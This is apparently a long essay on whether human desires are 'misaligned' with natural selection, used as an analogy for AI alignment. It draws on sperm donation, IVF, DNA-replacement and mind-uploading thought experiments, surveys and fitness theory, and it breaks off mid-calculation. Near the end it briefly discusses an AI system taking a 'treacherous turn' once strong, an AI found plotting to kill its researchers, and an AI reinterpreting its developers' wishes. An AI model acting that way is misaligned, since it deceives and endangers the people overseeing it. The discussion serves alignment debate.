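The burden of donating may keep some people away, and it is much greater for women. An egg donor has to inject hormones, usually for a week or more, and then have a minor operation. A sperm donor has to pass medical screening and visit a clinic repeatedly, which is tedious but not dangerous. Men's reluctance is therefore better evidence about values. Donors of either sex may also worry about meeting the children later, or about what a spouse would think.

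Many countries limit by law how many families can use one donor, and some let the children learn who the donor was. These rules reduce the reproductive gain from donating and may put men off, but even with a limit of ten families, a donor could have more genetic children than almost any father he knows. Sperm banks also reject many applicants, so some men who would like to donate can't.

Ignorance explains less than one might expect about why most men don't donate sperm, because people usually find out about the things they want. Most adults know that sperm banks exist, though many have probably never thought of donation as a way to have more descendants. Someone who cared about reproductive fitness as much as most people care about money would have looked into donating by the age of twenty-five.

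This evidence doesn't show exactly how many men would donate if it were easy, private and free of legal trouble, and the number might be much higher than it is now. But if wanting to spread one's genes were a common motive, it would have to be a weak one for obstacles of this size to stop men from donating so often.

Some people go to great lengths to have many children. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell mentions men who work hard to father as many children as they can through sperm donation for little or no pay, and others who commit serious crimes to do so. Cannell's opponent names one such criminal, the fertility doctor Cline, and agrees that Cline and the most prolific donors mostly count as pursuing fitness. He would probably include women who freely decide to have a dozen children. He excludes Elon Musk, whom Cannell had brought up as a man on course for very high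 fitness, because Musk, though he has many children, could have had far more by donating sperm.

Cannell replies to the Musk example that people needn't pursue fitness consciously. He thinks the brain usually pushes them towards it in ways they don't notice. This reasonably describes wanting children, but it makes the claim much weaker. If any drive that tends to produce offspring counts as pursuing fitness, then so does wanting sex, and, as with the forager, we can't tell from people's choices whether they want sex or fitness. Musk's failure to donate sperm is informative because donation serves very little besides fitness.

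The motives of prolific donors are also uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who try hardest to pass on their genes mainly enjoy beating the competition. A donor might also like to feel needed by the families he helps. These motives would probably lead to different choices between, say, fifty children the donor could meet and a hundred whom nobody would ever connect with him.

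Infertility patients' choices are harder to reconcile with the view that people don't care about their genes. Many couples go through repeated rounds of IVF with their own eggs and sperm, even though an older woman would often have a better chance of having a baby with a donor's eggs. These couples seem to want a child who is genetically theirs, not just a child to raise.

IVF patients may have several reasons for wanting a genetically related child. Some hope that the child will look like them or their partner, and others worry that relatives won't accept a donor's child, or that the child will go looking for another parent. Some may care about the genetic link itself. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but doubt that most people care about genes specifically. The IVF patients give some reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares underestimate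 how much the genetic link matters, at least to people who have trouble having children.

Suppose a couple pays a great deal for a genetic child whom they will raise, but the man never considers having ten more whom other people would raise. A fitness maximizer might pay for the first child but would hardly pass up the other ten. Someone who wanted a child to love and didn't care about genes might also pass up the ten, but might not pay so much for a genetic child. The couple's choices make sense if they want a genetically related child *in their own family*. That desire is also a proxy, though it is closer to fitness than the desire for sex or status.

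Cannell thinks people also have a deeper drive to procreate. He cites the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply, and the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and legacies. But nobles usually cared about *legitimate* heirs, who could inherit the name and the land. A man who wanted only to spread his genes would have valued his illegitimate children just as much.

### Whether selection will raise fertility again

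Natural selection has not stopped. If some people want many children, and their children take after them, later generations will contain more such people. Contraception may speed this up, because when it is reliable, family size depends less on health, food and age at marriage and much more on how many children people want. Inherited differences in that desire then have more effect on who leaves descendants. A commenter on Cannell's post predicts that people may come to "really love getting children rather than enjoying sex".

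How fast this happens depends on how closely children's family sizes match their parents'. Suppose that one woman in a hundred has four surviving children, the others average 1.6, and daughters always belong to the same group as their mothers. The four-child group grows to about 14 per cent of women after three generations and half after five. By then, average fertility has risen from 1.6 to 2.8.

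Now suppose that only half the daughters in the large families go on to have large families themselves, and the other half behave like everyone else. Selection then raises the share of women with large families to one in six and no further, and average fertility settles at 2.0, slightly below replacement. Large families still produce the most daughters, but in every generation half of those daughters follow the majority instead.

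The Swedish records suggest that family size ran only weakly in families. People whose parents had seven or more children had 0.05 standard deviations more children than people whose parents had one or two, a difference Goodman and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The difference was small partly because more of the people from large families died young. People from large families did have more grandchildren, by 0.11 standard deviations. These effects may be larger for people born later, since most of this cohort had their children before the pill. The researchers had no genetic data, so they could not separate inherited desires from upbringing.

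Another commenter on Cannell's post doubts that selection will raise fertility much. He argues that if evolution could easily have made people want children more and sex less, it would have done so long ago. He thinks the differences between groups today are mostly cultural, so groups with large families are open to outside influence. Their birth rates have tended to fall as countries develop, and he expects that only a very rigid community could prevent this. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's finding that no country's own trend is levelling off fits his view. It can't refute the view that selection will raise fertility, because selection on family size would take several generations to show.

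A recovery in fertility would mean that people with different desires had replaced today's population, not that people today want to spread their genes. Those later people might not want to spread their genes either, because selection could raise birth rates just by making babies more appealing. Cannell also suggests that if every other mechanism failed, the genes of people who deliberately maximize fitness would spread. That could happen, but a stronger love of babies would raise birth rates with a much smaller change to human psychology.

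### Population growth as a sign of success

Cannell thinks critics have been looking at the wrong evidence. He argues that people have reshaped the world for about ten thousand years, mainly to get what their brains want. If those desires had conflicted badly with genetic fitness, that effort should have reduced the number of copies of human genes, but the number has risen enormously.

He isn't troubled by individuals who leave no children. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and he says that evolution works by trying out many variants, most of which fail. He also says that if intelligence often made a whole species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that then died out. But the absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that has ever built cities.

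His opponent replies that it matters *why* an individual fails to reproduce. A salmon that dies on its way upstream has failed, and so in a sense has a healthy couple who use contraception all their lives. Cannell is right that the two are equivalent in evolutionary terms if we count only genes. But unlike the salmon's death, the couple's childlessness is evidence of what they want, because they could have had children if they had tried.

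The opponent also thinks Cannell is counting the wrong thing. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total number of genes goes up. His example is a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms the whole species. To add numbers to his example, suppose everyone has 2.2 surviving children. A new gene gives each carrier 0.2 more, but everyone has 0.1 fewer for every tenth of the population that carries it. When half the population has the gene, carriers average 1.9 children and the others 1.7, so the gene keeps spreading. Once everyone has it, the average is 1.4, and the population is shrinking fast and may die out.

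Cannell finds this measure absurd because it would give a perfect score to a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten survivors carried it. He argues that selection also acts on groups and species, and that it has produced defences against such genes. His opponent accepts that this kind of selection exists but thinks it contributed very little to the design of humans compared with competition between genes within the species. He also notes that the two measures differ less while a population has room to grow, because a gene can then spread without displacing its rivals.

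The opponent's next objection would apply even if Cannell were counting the right thing. People invented farming, medicine and engines to get food, health and comfort, and the population grew as a by-product because more people survived. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a species with quite different desires might also have grown for a while. The opponent therefore thinks that people's behavior shows more about what they want once they no longer have to struggle for the means to act. Cannell replies that this argument is circular because calling the growth temporary assumes a future decline.

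Since 1990, people have become richer, lived longer and had fewer children, which gives some support to the by-product account. The population is still growing, but this is a poor guide to what people are choosing now, because past growth has left many people young enough to have children. The United Nations attributes 79 per cent of the growth it expects up to 2054 to this age structure. It expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the peak in 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026).

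Even a large decline in population would hardly affect Cannell's argument. He gives humanity a score of over ten thousand and a typical great ape a score of 1. The human population would have to fall below about a million for its score to drop that far.

Whether people's choices have already lowered the target depends on how one measures it, whereas the missed gain appears on every measure.

| Measure of the target | Has it fallen? | Is there a missed gain? |
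|---|---|---|
| Total number of human gene copies | Not yet, since the population is still growing | Yes, since most couples could raise more children |
| Births per woman | Yes, from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 | Yes |
| A person's share of the next generation's genes | It falls for some people and rises for others | Yes, for nearly everyone who could have more children or donate |

The last measure cannot fall for humanity as a whole, because the shares always add up to one. If every couple had two children instead of six, each couple's share of the next generation would stay the same. But if a single couple kept having six, their share would be three times that of any other couple, and hardly any couples take advantage of this.

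Births per woman is misleading in a different way, because it doesn't account for how many children survive. For most of prehistory the human population grew very slowly, so the average woman can't have left many more than two children who lived to have children of their own. A woman today who has two children, both of whom will very probably grow up, leaves about as many surviving children as her distant ancestors did. But unlike most of them, she could have raised many more.

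The missed gain is better evidence of what people want than the total is, since a total can rise for reasons unrelated to anyone's aims. By the end of his dialogue with Cannell, the opponent had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because he no longer thinks evolution has goals. He now says that humans are "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced agents who try to get another.

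## Thought experiments and surveys on DNA replacement and mind uploading

Infertile couples who pay for repeated rounds of IVF want a child who is genetically theirs, but they may want a likeness or a family tie rather than the DNA itself. No existing option lets parents give up only the DNA and keep the other two, so people's choices so far don't show whether they want the DNA for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares have imagined options that would separate the DNA from the likeness and the family tie.

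### The imagined offers

The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It* describe a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. Treated people never fall ill and stay healthy for much longer. The treatment doesn't change anyone's personality and has no harmful side effects, so ordinary caution about new medicine can't explain a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled to hear that their children had received it. Some people might refuse at first, but nearly everyone would have the treatment once it was proven, cheap and reliable. They conclude that people like having children and families, and don't care about propagating their DNA.

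The scenario assumes that parents love a particular child and would love her just as much whatever her cells contained. The treatment resembles option D in the made-up example, which was attractive but did nothing for the target, but only if doctors also replace the DNA in her eggs. If they left her eggs unchanged, she would live longer and could have more genetic children, so a fitness maximizer would want the treatment for her too.

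Parents who care a good deal about the family's DNA could also accept the treatment for the sake of their daughter's health. The test would be sharper if the clinic offered to freeze some of her untreated reproductive tissue for a small fee. Parents who cared even slightly about the DNA would pay, as would some who only wanted insurance in case the treatment failed. If hardly anyone paid, Yudkowsky and Soares would have much better evidence.

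In an essay, Soares asks whether parents whose children were going to move to silicon would protest that this destroyed almost all the value at stake. He expects them to say no. But a mother who thought the move would destroy a tenth of the value could also say no, so her answer shows only that genomes aren't most of what she cares about. She also has to assume that the silicon children would be conscious, happy and really hers, because if she doubts that, she will protest for reasons unrelated to genes.

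In the same essay, Soares imagines an offer to kill you now and replace you with an entity that would use your atoms to spread your particular genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would find this about the best offer imaginable, but Soares expects everyone else to find it abhorrent. To show that dying isn't the whole problem, he says he would jump at the chance if the entity would instead pursue what he would want on reflection. But he would also expect that entity to bring him back before long, so the second offer changes both the entity's goals and, probably, whether his death is permanent.

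Refusing Soares's offer shows only that people want more than to spread their genes, which he regards as uncontroversial. Similarly, a mother who cares whether her son is happy might refuse to let someone kill her and replace her with a machine devoted to his happiness, because she also wants to live and to bring him up herself. The DNA treatment bears on the stronger claim that most people don't care about their genes at all.

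Soares also imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a reasoning module that better serves the purposes the enjoyment evolved for, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. In case potential mates would find you duller afterwards, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Soares would refuse. He grants that no small change to human psychology is likely to raise fitness very much, because selection would probably have found it already. The offer is therefore less realistic than it first seems.

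Mind uploading is the least clear-cut of these scenarios. The usual version preserves a person's memories and character and offers a very long life, but it removes the body along with the DNA and may not preserve the person at all.

| Offer | What stays the same | What it gives | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA treatment for a child | Her personality and safety | Health and a longer life | Her DNA |
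| Children move to silicon | Presumably their minds | Soares doesn't specify | Their bodies and DNA |
| Replacement by a fitness maximizer | Your atoms | An enormous spread of your genes | Your life |
| Reasoning module for beauty | Your appeal to mates | Choices that serve fitness better | Your enjoyment of what you see |
| Mind uploading | Your memories and character | Perhaps a very long life | Your body and DNA, and perhaps your life |

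### Whether people would accept

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like, they have taken it. Their examples are tasty food and sex without reproduction. But eating a doughnut or taking the pill doesn't make people wonder whether they will still exist afterwards, as DNA replacement or mind uploading might.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether someone survives mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces her brain. Of the roughly one thousand who answered, 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies, 28 per cent thought she survives, and the rest gave some other answer. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey. The organizers put this question, along with fifty-nine others, to a random sixth of respondents and to anyone else who chose to answer extra questions,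 so people who enjoy such puzzles were probably overrepresented.

Someone who thinks uploading is death has an excellent reason to refuse it, even if she doesn't care about her genes. The result therefore makes it less likely that people would rush to upload themselves, but it isn't evidence that they are attached to their DNA. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and rebuilds her elsewhere out of new matter, presumably with the same genetic sequence. Forty per cent of philosophers said that the traveller dies, and 35 per cent said that she survives. So much of the resistance to uploading also appears in a case where the genetic sequence is preserved, although partly different people answered the two questions.

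Neither question was about what philosophers themselves would do, but another was. When asked whether they would choose immortality, 45 per cent said yes and 41 per cent said no. Many of them, then, do not want something that uploading's enthusiasts assume is a benefit. The DNA treatment promises a longer and healthier life, which is more modest and easier to want.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, by Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, provides some evidence about the wider public. It covers four studies, including a pilot, with 952 participants in total, according to the abstract that Sotala (2018) quotes in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*. People who valued purity more tended to condemn uploading more strongly, as did people more easily disgusted by sexual matters. Older people also condemned it more than younger people,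 while people more familiar with science fiction tended to approve of it more. Sotala also reports that the researchers ruled out several other explanations, including differences in personality, values and the tendency to think rationally.

The link with sexual disgust surprised the researchers, because uploading has no obvious connection with choosing a mate. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggests that the link may exist because nobody can have biological children with a person who has become software. If he is right, an inherited drive is leading people to avoid an option that would leave them with fewer descendants, even though their ancestors never encountered anything like it. That would count against the idea that old drives reliably fail when new options appear. But he proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and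 people who care about purity may simply dislike anything that seems unnatural.

The age difference might mean that attitudes will soften as people who grew up with the idea replace those who didn't, or that people turn against uploading as they get older. The link with science fiction might exist because reading it makes people more open to uploading, or because people who already like the thought of living in a computer look for novels about it.

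These studies measured moral attitudes, which are an uncertain guide to what people would choose. Someone might think that strangers should be free to upload themselves but not want to do it, or condemn uploading for years and then ask for it when dying. People who fear death tend to approve of uploading, while those who believe in an afterlife tend to disapprove. Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology* describes a later study of 1,007 people, which found more approval among those who score high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. If some people did upload themselves early on, they might therefore be an unusual group, and their choice would be weak evidence about everyone else.

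Even people interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, have doubts about mind uploading. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about themselves in 200 years, after an upload that destroyed the brain, as about themselves today. The survey's author was baffled that the figure was so high, but more than half of respondents still cared less about the uploaded person. Some of them may have cared less because of the 200 years rather than the upload.

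People also tend to prefer what they already have, which can distort their answers about imaginary options. The best-known demonstration uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked while your body floated in a tank. In the PhilPapers Survey, 77 per cent of philosophers said they would not enter it and 13 per cent said they would. Philosophers often conclude that people value contact with reality, not just pleasant experiences.

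Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could either stay or return to their real lives. Opinion divided roughly evenly, even when the real life was that of a very rich artist, and most people chose to stay when real life meant prison. If contact with reality mattered as much as the usual answers suggest, most people would have chosen to leave. At least part of the reluctance to enter the machine therefore seems to be reluctance to give up a familiar life.

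The same reversal works for the DNA treatment. Suppose people's cells have contained the new machinery for generations, and a doctor offers to put DNA back into your daughter. She would catch colds, might get cancer and would probably die in her eighties, but her cells would carry the genes of her distant ancestors. It is hard to imagine many parents agreeing. So if attachment to the familiar affects people's answers about the original treatment, it probably makes them less willing to accept the treatment.

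The uploading thought experiment is harder to reverse. Suppose you learn that someone uploaded you ten years ago, and that you can now return to a human body. Many people would presumably stay uploaded. But the reversal also changes which choice is risky. A biological person may die by uploading, whereas an upload risks nothing by staying and may die by returning to a body. Her choice to stay could therefore reflect a wish to survive as much as a preference for the life she knows.

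Heritable gene editing, in which doctors change an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants inherit, is probably the closest realistic counterpart to the DNA treatment. In the PhilPapers Survey's broader question about human genetic engineering, 64 per cent of philosophers considered it permissible and 19 per cent impermissible. Again, people who think something should be allowed may not want it for their own child. Editing also leaves nearly all of the genome unchanged, so parents could gladly correct one disease gene and still insist that the other twenty thousand genes come from them.

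The DNA treatment would probably be popular if it worked as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The most common reason for refusing to upload is that it may kill you, and they stipulate that the treatment carries no such risk. Real parents would have to be convinced of this, which might take a very long time. The surveys give no good reason to expect that uploading itself would be generally accepted.

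Human DNA might survive even if most people accepted the treatment. If 99 per cent of today's 8.2 billion people took it, 82 million would not. On Jacob Cannell's scale, those 82 million would score more than a hundred times higher than a typical great ape species. If they had more children than the average couple and raised them to refuse the treatment, their numbers would grow.

### Whether accepting would count as defection

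Suppose nearly everyone does accept. Whether that is a defection depends on what the target was.

Steven Byrnes points out that human history fits at least three descriptions of what natural selection rewarded: copies of DNA, copies of any nucleic acid (the family of molecules that includes DNA and RNA), or copies of anything that does the same job. Every human ancestor passed on her genes as DNA, so all three descriptions fit every case so far. They would diverge in a future where people's cells contained something else, and nothing in the past settles which description to use, just as the forager's past choices didn't settle what she wanted.

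"Anything that does the same job" can also mean more than one thing. One version of the DNA treatment might copy the information in a child's genes into a tougher material, correcting only the genes that cause disease. Her own children could still inherit her grandfather's nose. Another version might replace her genes with standard machinery that is the same in every child. If the target is the spread of a family's genetic information, the first version serves it well, because the carriers of that information live longer and never fall ill, while the second defeats it, because the child's cells no longer contain anything specific to her parents.

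Parents might well accept the translation but object to the standard machinery. If so, they would care about heredity but not about the DNA molecule. This would fit both what IVF patients do and Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that people may care about passing on some of their traits. Whether it would fit their further claim that people don't care about genes depends on whether "genes" means the molecule or the information it carries.

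In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell says that the units evolution replicates are ultimately sequences of bits. Taken literally, this would make it very easy to spread one's genes. Anyone can pay a laboratory to sequence their genome and then copy the file a million times, but hardly anyone has shown interest in doing so. Most people would say that such files don't count because they don't build bodies that make more copies. But then doing "the same job" as DNA has to include building a body of some kind, and it isn't clear that an upload's software would qualify.

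An upload need not contain any genes. To emulate a brain, engineers would have to record how its cells connect and behave, but they could discard the genome. If a woman uploaded herself and then made a thousand copies, she would leave a thousand minds very like hers, without her DNA or the information in it. But if she uploaded herself at seventy, after raising four children, her genetic fitness would fall by almost nothing. Uploading reduces fitness when the people uploaded would otherwise have had children or helped their relatives to have them.

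The table shows how different targets would score four choices. A loss can be a fall in the target or a missed gain.

| Possible target | Contraception | Translated genes | Standard machinery | Uploading before having children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a family's genes in DNA | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Copies in any nucleic acid | Loss | Loss, unless the new material is a nucleic acid | Loss | Loss |
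| Copies in anything that does the same job | Loss | Gain | Loss | Loss, unless the genes go too |
| Continued existence in some form | Unclear | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Using contraception and never donating sperm both count as losses on all three genetic targets, except when couples use contraception only to space their children. The ambiguity weakens the futuristic examples far more than the ordinary ones, so sperm banks are a better example than uploading for showing that people already pass up chances to spread their genes.

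It is also unclear *whose* success is in question. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* complains that "inclusive genetic fitness" conflates the fitness of an organism with the frequency of a gene, which can conflict. A man with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half his children, so if he has five, they carry 2.5 copies on average. If a different gene gets into 90 per cent of his children but damages his sperm, so that he has only four, it leaves 3.6 copies on average, while most of his other genes leave two instead of 2.5. The gene can therefore spread even though it lowers the man's fitness.

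Other measures of evolutionary success give odder results. A commenter on Cannell's post suggests total body mass, by which humans rank second to cattle, which are so numerous only because people eat them. A species of weightless uploads would score zero. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* makes the related point that bacteria or trees arguably make up more of life as a whole than humans do. The reply there is roughly "so what?", which seems fair, since a critic of human motives is not asking what evolution usually produces. But it leaves open how much we can learn from one species about the general tendencies of selection.

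### Selection for existence

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, thinks that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, and that the usual story gets its target wrong. Selection favours things that arise easily, things that last and, above all, things that copy themselves while they last. Genes are a particularly good example, but so are catchy ideas, useful tools and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By this standard humanity may be doing astonishingly well, because people could spread to other galaxies and last for an enormously long time, whether or not their cells contain DNA. Grace grants that we may well destroy ourselves first, and that a species obsessed with its own survival would probably do better. But she finds it striking that humans might be among the very few things that could take over a universe.

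For Grace, then, parents who accept the DNA treatment aren't defecting at all. Their children will last longer, and so may humanity.

Her critics reply, much as Cannell's opponent replied to him, that she has confused the survival of a group with success inside it. An equation due to the geneticist George Price makes the difference plain. If offspring resemble their parents, selection changes the average value of a trait z by

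Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the number of offspring an individual leaves and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring.

Suppose half of a population of asexual animals carry a certain gene, so that z is 1 for them and 0 for the others. Carriers leave three offspring each and the others leave one. The covariance is 0.5 and the average is 2, so the carriers' share rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters, while the population doubles. If every animal instead left a quarter as many offspring, carriers would average 0.75 and the others 0.25. The covariance would be 0.125 and the average 0.5, so the carriers' share would again rise by 0.25, but the population would halve. The equation has no term for the population's survival.

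Plants give a real example of selection that leaves a whole population worse off. Among fruit-bearing bushes, a plant that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water and nutrients, so trunks spread. But a trunk takes a lot of energy to grow, and when every plant has one, the trees shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Grace could answer that she didn't mean only competition within a species. Species also survive or die out, and after a billion years only the kinds of thing that lasted will remain. Some biologists have taken a similar idea seriously. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives four definitions of fitness, including Thodayan fitness, which is roughly the chance of still having descendants after a very long time. A species of careful parents with small families might score well on this measure. For a species of uploads, the score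 would depend on what counts as a descendant.

A bigger problem is that the desire for sex, the taste for sugar and the love of children are intricate mechanisms that came from many generations in which some genes spread faster than their rivals, not from a contest between kinds of thing that last and kinds that don't. Cannell's opponent makes this point in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. If you can run an enormous search, pick its most spectacular result and then say that result was the goal all along, no search can ever fail. Existence is an especially easy goal to meet because, as some critics note, even a dead, cold universe would persist very well.

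Human survival is also weak evidence that people have inherited existence as a goal. Like population growth, it can be a by-product of wanting other things, since people generally need to be alive to get what they want. One of Grace's commenters adds that he would be far more optimistic about developers' chances if they only needed an AI system to be good at surviving.

Cannell dismisses disputes about evolution's exact utility function as "nitpick arguments" because he thinks humans score well on any reasonable version of it. But individual people still miss chances to score higher on most of these versions.

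### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that fitness was ever the target. When birds hunted moths in the sooty cities of industrial England, dark moths survived better and became common. When the air got cleaner, pale moths took over again. Sotala thinks it is more accurate to say that selection favoured darkness first and paleness later, although biologists can also say that fitness was under selection throughout.

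He makes the point with the example of a moth breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene for paleness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. He lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes a hundred eggs or sperm, the 120 original copies of the gene for paleness become 5,400, and the 80 copies of the alternative gene become 2,600. The gene for paleness therefore has a fitness of 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the alternative gene has a fitness of 2,600 / 80 = 32.5.

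The breeder wanted pale moths, and the two numbers only show how strongly he favoured them. If he had preferred dark moths, the other gene would have had the higher fitness, so it would be very odd to say that he was trying to produce fit moths. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports Sotala here. It argues that on each of its four definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of how intense selection is, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

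Sotala concludes that we should ask which desires selection favoured and whether people still have them. Mostly they do. People want sex, want children and want to look after them, and selection favoured all three desires because none was enough alone. He also rejects the idea that contraception suddenly broke the link between sex and descendants, since foragers could always limit their families by killing or neglecting newborns. He cites research on the Ayoreo of Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, and on the Ache of Paraguay, who disposed of about a fifth of their children. Parents in such societies already weighed a child against their own safety and the burden of carrying the child between camps. On this view, a modern couple with one child and two careers have inherited the same mixture of desires but weigh them in different conditions.

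His account implies, surprisingly, that parents who choose the DNA treatment are fully loyal to the desire that selection favoured. Selection favoured people who tried to keep their children alive and well, and these parents are doing exactly that. A forager who had lost two babies to fever would understand their choice. The parents are still defecting if the standard is copies of DNA.

One commenter accepts most of Sotala's biology but still thinks fitness is special. The breeder chose a colour, and fitness followed from his choice. In the wild, the soot came first, and dark moths became common *because* they survived and had more offspring. Another commenter observes that an animal's whole history could be described as selection for a single conditional rule, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is hot". With enough conditions, the rule becomes a list of everything that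 would have raised fitness in each past environment, which is close to what people mean when they call fitness the target.

This seems to correctly explain why moths changed colour, but it doesn't show that fitness could have been a *goal* that humans were meant to acquire. Sotala's best point is that selection rewarded specific desires in specific conditions, and humans ended up with more or less those desires.

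Sotala and his critic disagree less than they seem to. Sotala accepts that a drive can persist after its effects have changed, and that the original reason for a drive doesn't guarantee what it will do in a new setting. He objects to the stronger claim that humans now behave in ways that have nothing to do with what selection favoured. His critic replies that the weaker claim is enough for the argument. Abstract desires, such as the fear of death, can quickly produce very new behaviour because people reason about how to satisfy them. People had always hated disease, but nobody had ever eradicated one until modern vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox. Sotala answers that our ancestors would have welcomed this. They might not have welcomed uploading, but it would be an attempt to satisfy a very old wish not to die.

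### If evolution had no target

If evolution had no target, either because Sotala is right or because Byrnes's ambiguity cannot be resolved, then nobody has defected from it, and humanity has neither succeeded nor failed at meeting it. Both Cannell's claim that evolution solved alignment and the claim that it failed would then be meaningless.

Most men who could donate sperm don't, and parents would probably love a child whose cells contained no DNA. Neither fact depends on what evolution was for. The reasoning about V and O in the made-up example also holds, because O can be any quantity an observer wants to track. People whose wants coincided with some effect in the past may stop producing that effect when their options change.

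That alone shows little, though. Our ancestors' choices also went along with leaving footprints, and it is unsurprising that people in cities leave fewer of them and don't mind. The spread of genes is different because it *explains* why people have the desires they have, whereas leaving footprints had no effect on those desires. So even without a target, we can say that selection filtered human desires by one of their effects for a very long time, and that it produced people who keep the desires when the effect is gone. Cannell's opponent needs only this to call humans "selection-misaligned".

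This weaker claim covers contraception and sperm donation. It doesn't settle the DNA treatment, because genes explain human desires equally well whether we describe them as stretches of DNA or as information that happens to be stored in DNA. We can still predict that parents would choose the treatment. Whether they would be losing the effect that shaped them or preserving it in a better material depends on how we extend the word "gene" to cases it was never meant for.

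Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but he doesn't find this reassuring. If evolution could tell us that it had meant us to stick to our genes, he says, we wouldn't much care. He fears that an AI system would regard its developers the same way and notice that their wishes, too, fit more than one description. Unlike evolution, developers have wishes and can object during training, so Byrnes prefers to compare them with an imaginary designer he calls Ev.

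## Whether a predicted defection is evidence about present values

Nobody has yet offered parents a treatment that replaces their child's DNA, and nobody has uploaded a human mind, but many participants in this debate feel confident about how people would respond to such offers. Can a choice that we only expect people to make be evidence of what they want now?

The question came up in an online comment thread before Cannell made his full case. One participant called it ridiculous to say that evolution had failed to align humans, since there are nearly ten billion of us and only a few million of the other primates. Another agreed that this is true today, but wondered whether humans just haven't taken their "treacherous turn" yet, a term AI safety researchers use for when a system that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so once it is strong. This participant suggested that everyone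 might one day upload their minds and reproduce digitally, and human genes would disappear. The first participant replied that this put an enormous probability on a very specific future, since uploading may never be affordable for everyone and people are too varied to all choose it.

The doubter then claimed only that humans *may* stop serving their genes, and that uploading is one of several ways this could happen. They might also rewrite most of the genome, or wipe themselves out with nuclear weapons or an engineered disease. Adding routes makes the forecast easier to believe, because five independent routes with a one-in-ten chance each give a 41 per cent chance that at least one occurs. It also makes the forecast harder to test. Nuclear weapons are a poor example, however. Creatures who cared only about spreading their own genes would compete fiercely for land and food, so they would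 have at least as much reason as we do to build such weapons, and they might also blow themselves up by accident.

In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell generalizes the complaint. He caricatures his critics as arguing that brains haven't shown any misalignment yet but are about to because doom is coming, so evolution failed, so doom is likely. He says that for a rational mind, evidence is strictly historical. He appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computable theory, favours the simpler ones and revises their weights as data come in, without ever counting its own predictions as data.

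A commenter tests this rule with an example. If researchers look inside an AI system and find that it is plotting to kill them, they have hard evidence of what the system wants, even though they are still alive. Cannell agrees, because the researchers have observed a state of the system rather than just predicted what it will do. The commenter thinks the human case is similar, since some transhumanists say they will give up their biological bodies as soon as they can.

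Cannell's opponent relies on the same distinction in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. He says that people's stated and felt intentions are historical evidence about their intentions. He mentions the opportunities that people pass up, such as sperm donation, but he also reports that he feels revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of copies of him and that he hopes to end the era of DNA copying. He imagines that others feel the same. Even Cannell hopes for "some decoupling eventually", because the alternative is to be fruitful and multiply for ever. When a critic calls this hope misalignment, Cannell grants that he is somewhat misaligned with a target of literal DNA copies, though not completely, since he is having children.

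These are real observations, but they come from very few people, and people who argue about AI online are unusual. Another commenter says that nearly everyone whose opinion he knows would like to move beyond biological life, but admits that his sample may represent only people involved in AI. Cannell also objects that such opinions are about as useful as opinions from 1900 would have been for predicting 2023. That is a good reason not to use them as forecasts, but people can still be good sources on what they want now, just as a Londoner in 1900 who hoped to travel by flying machine was a good source on what he wanted then.

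### A worked example

We can use made-up numbers to show where the circularity lies. Suppose we start at even odds between two hypotheses. The first is that people have proxy values, so they mostly want things that used to go along with spreading their genes. The second is that they have target values, so they want to spread their genes.

We then look at what people do and say today. Suppose this evidence has a probability of 0.8 if people have proxy values and 0.1 if they have target values. By Bayes' rule, the probability of proxy values becomes

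0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

Next we make a forecast. Suppose the chance that people will defect when some future option arrives is 0.7 if they have proxy values and 0.05 if they have target values. The overall chance of a defection is

0.89 × 0.7 + 0.11 × 0.05 ≈ 0.63.

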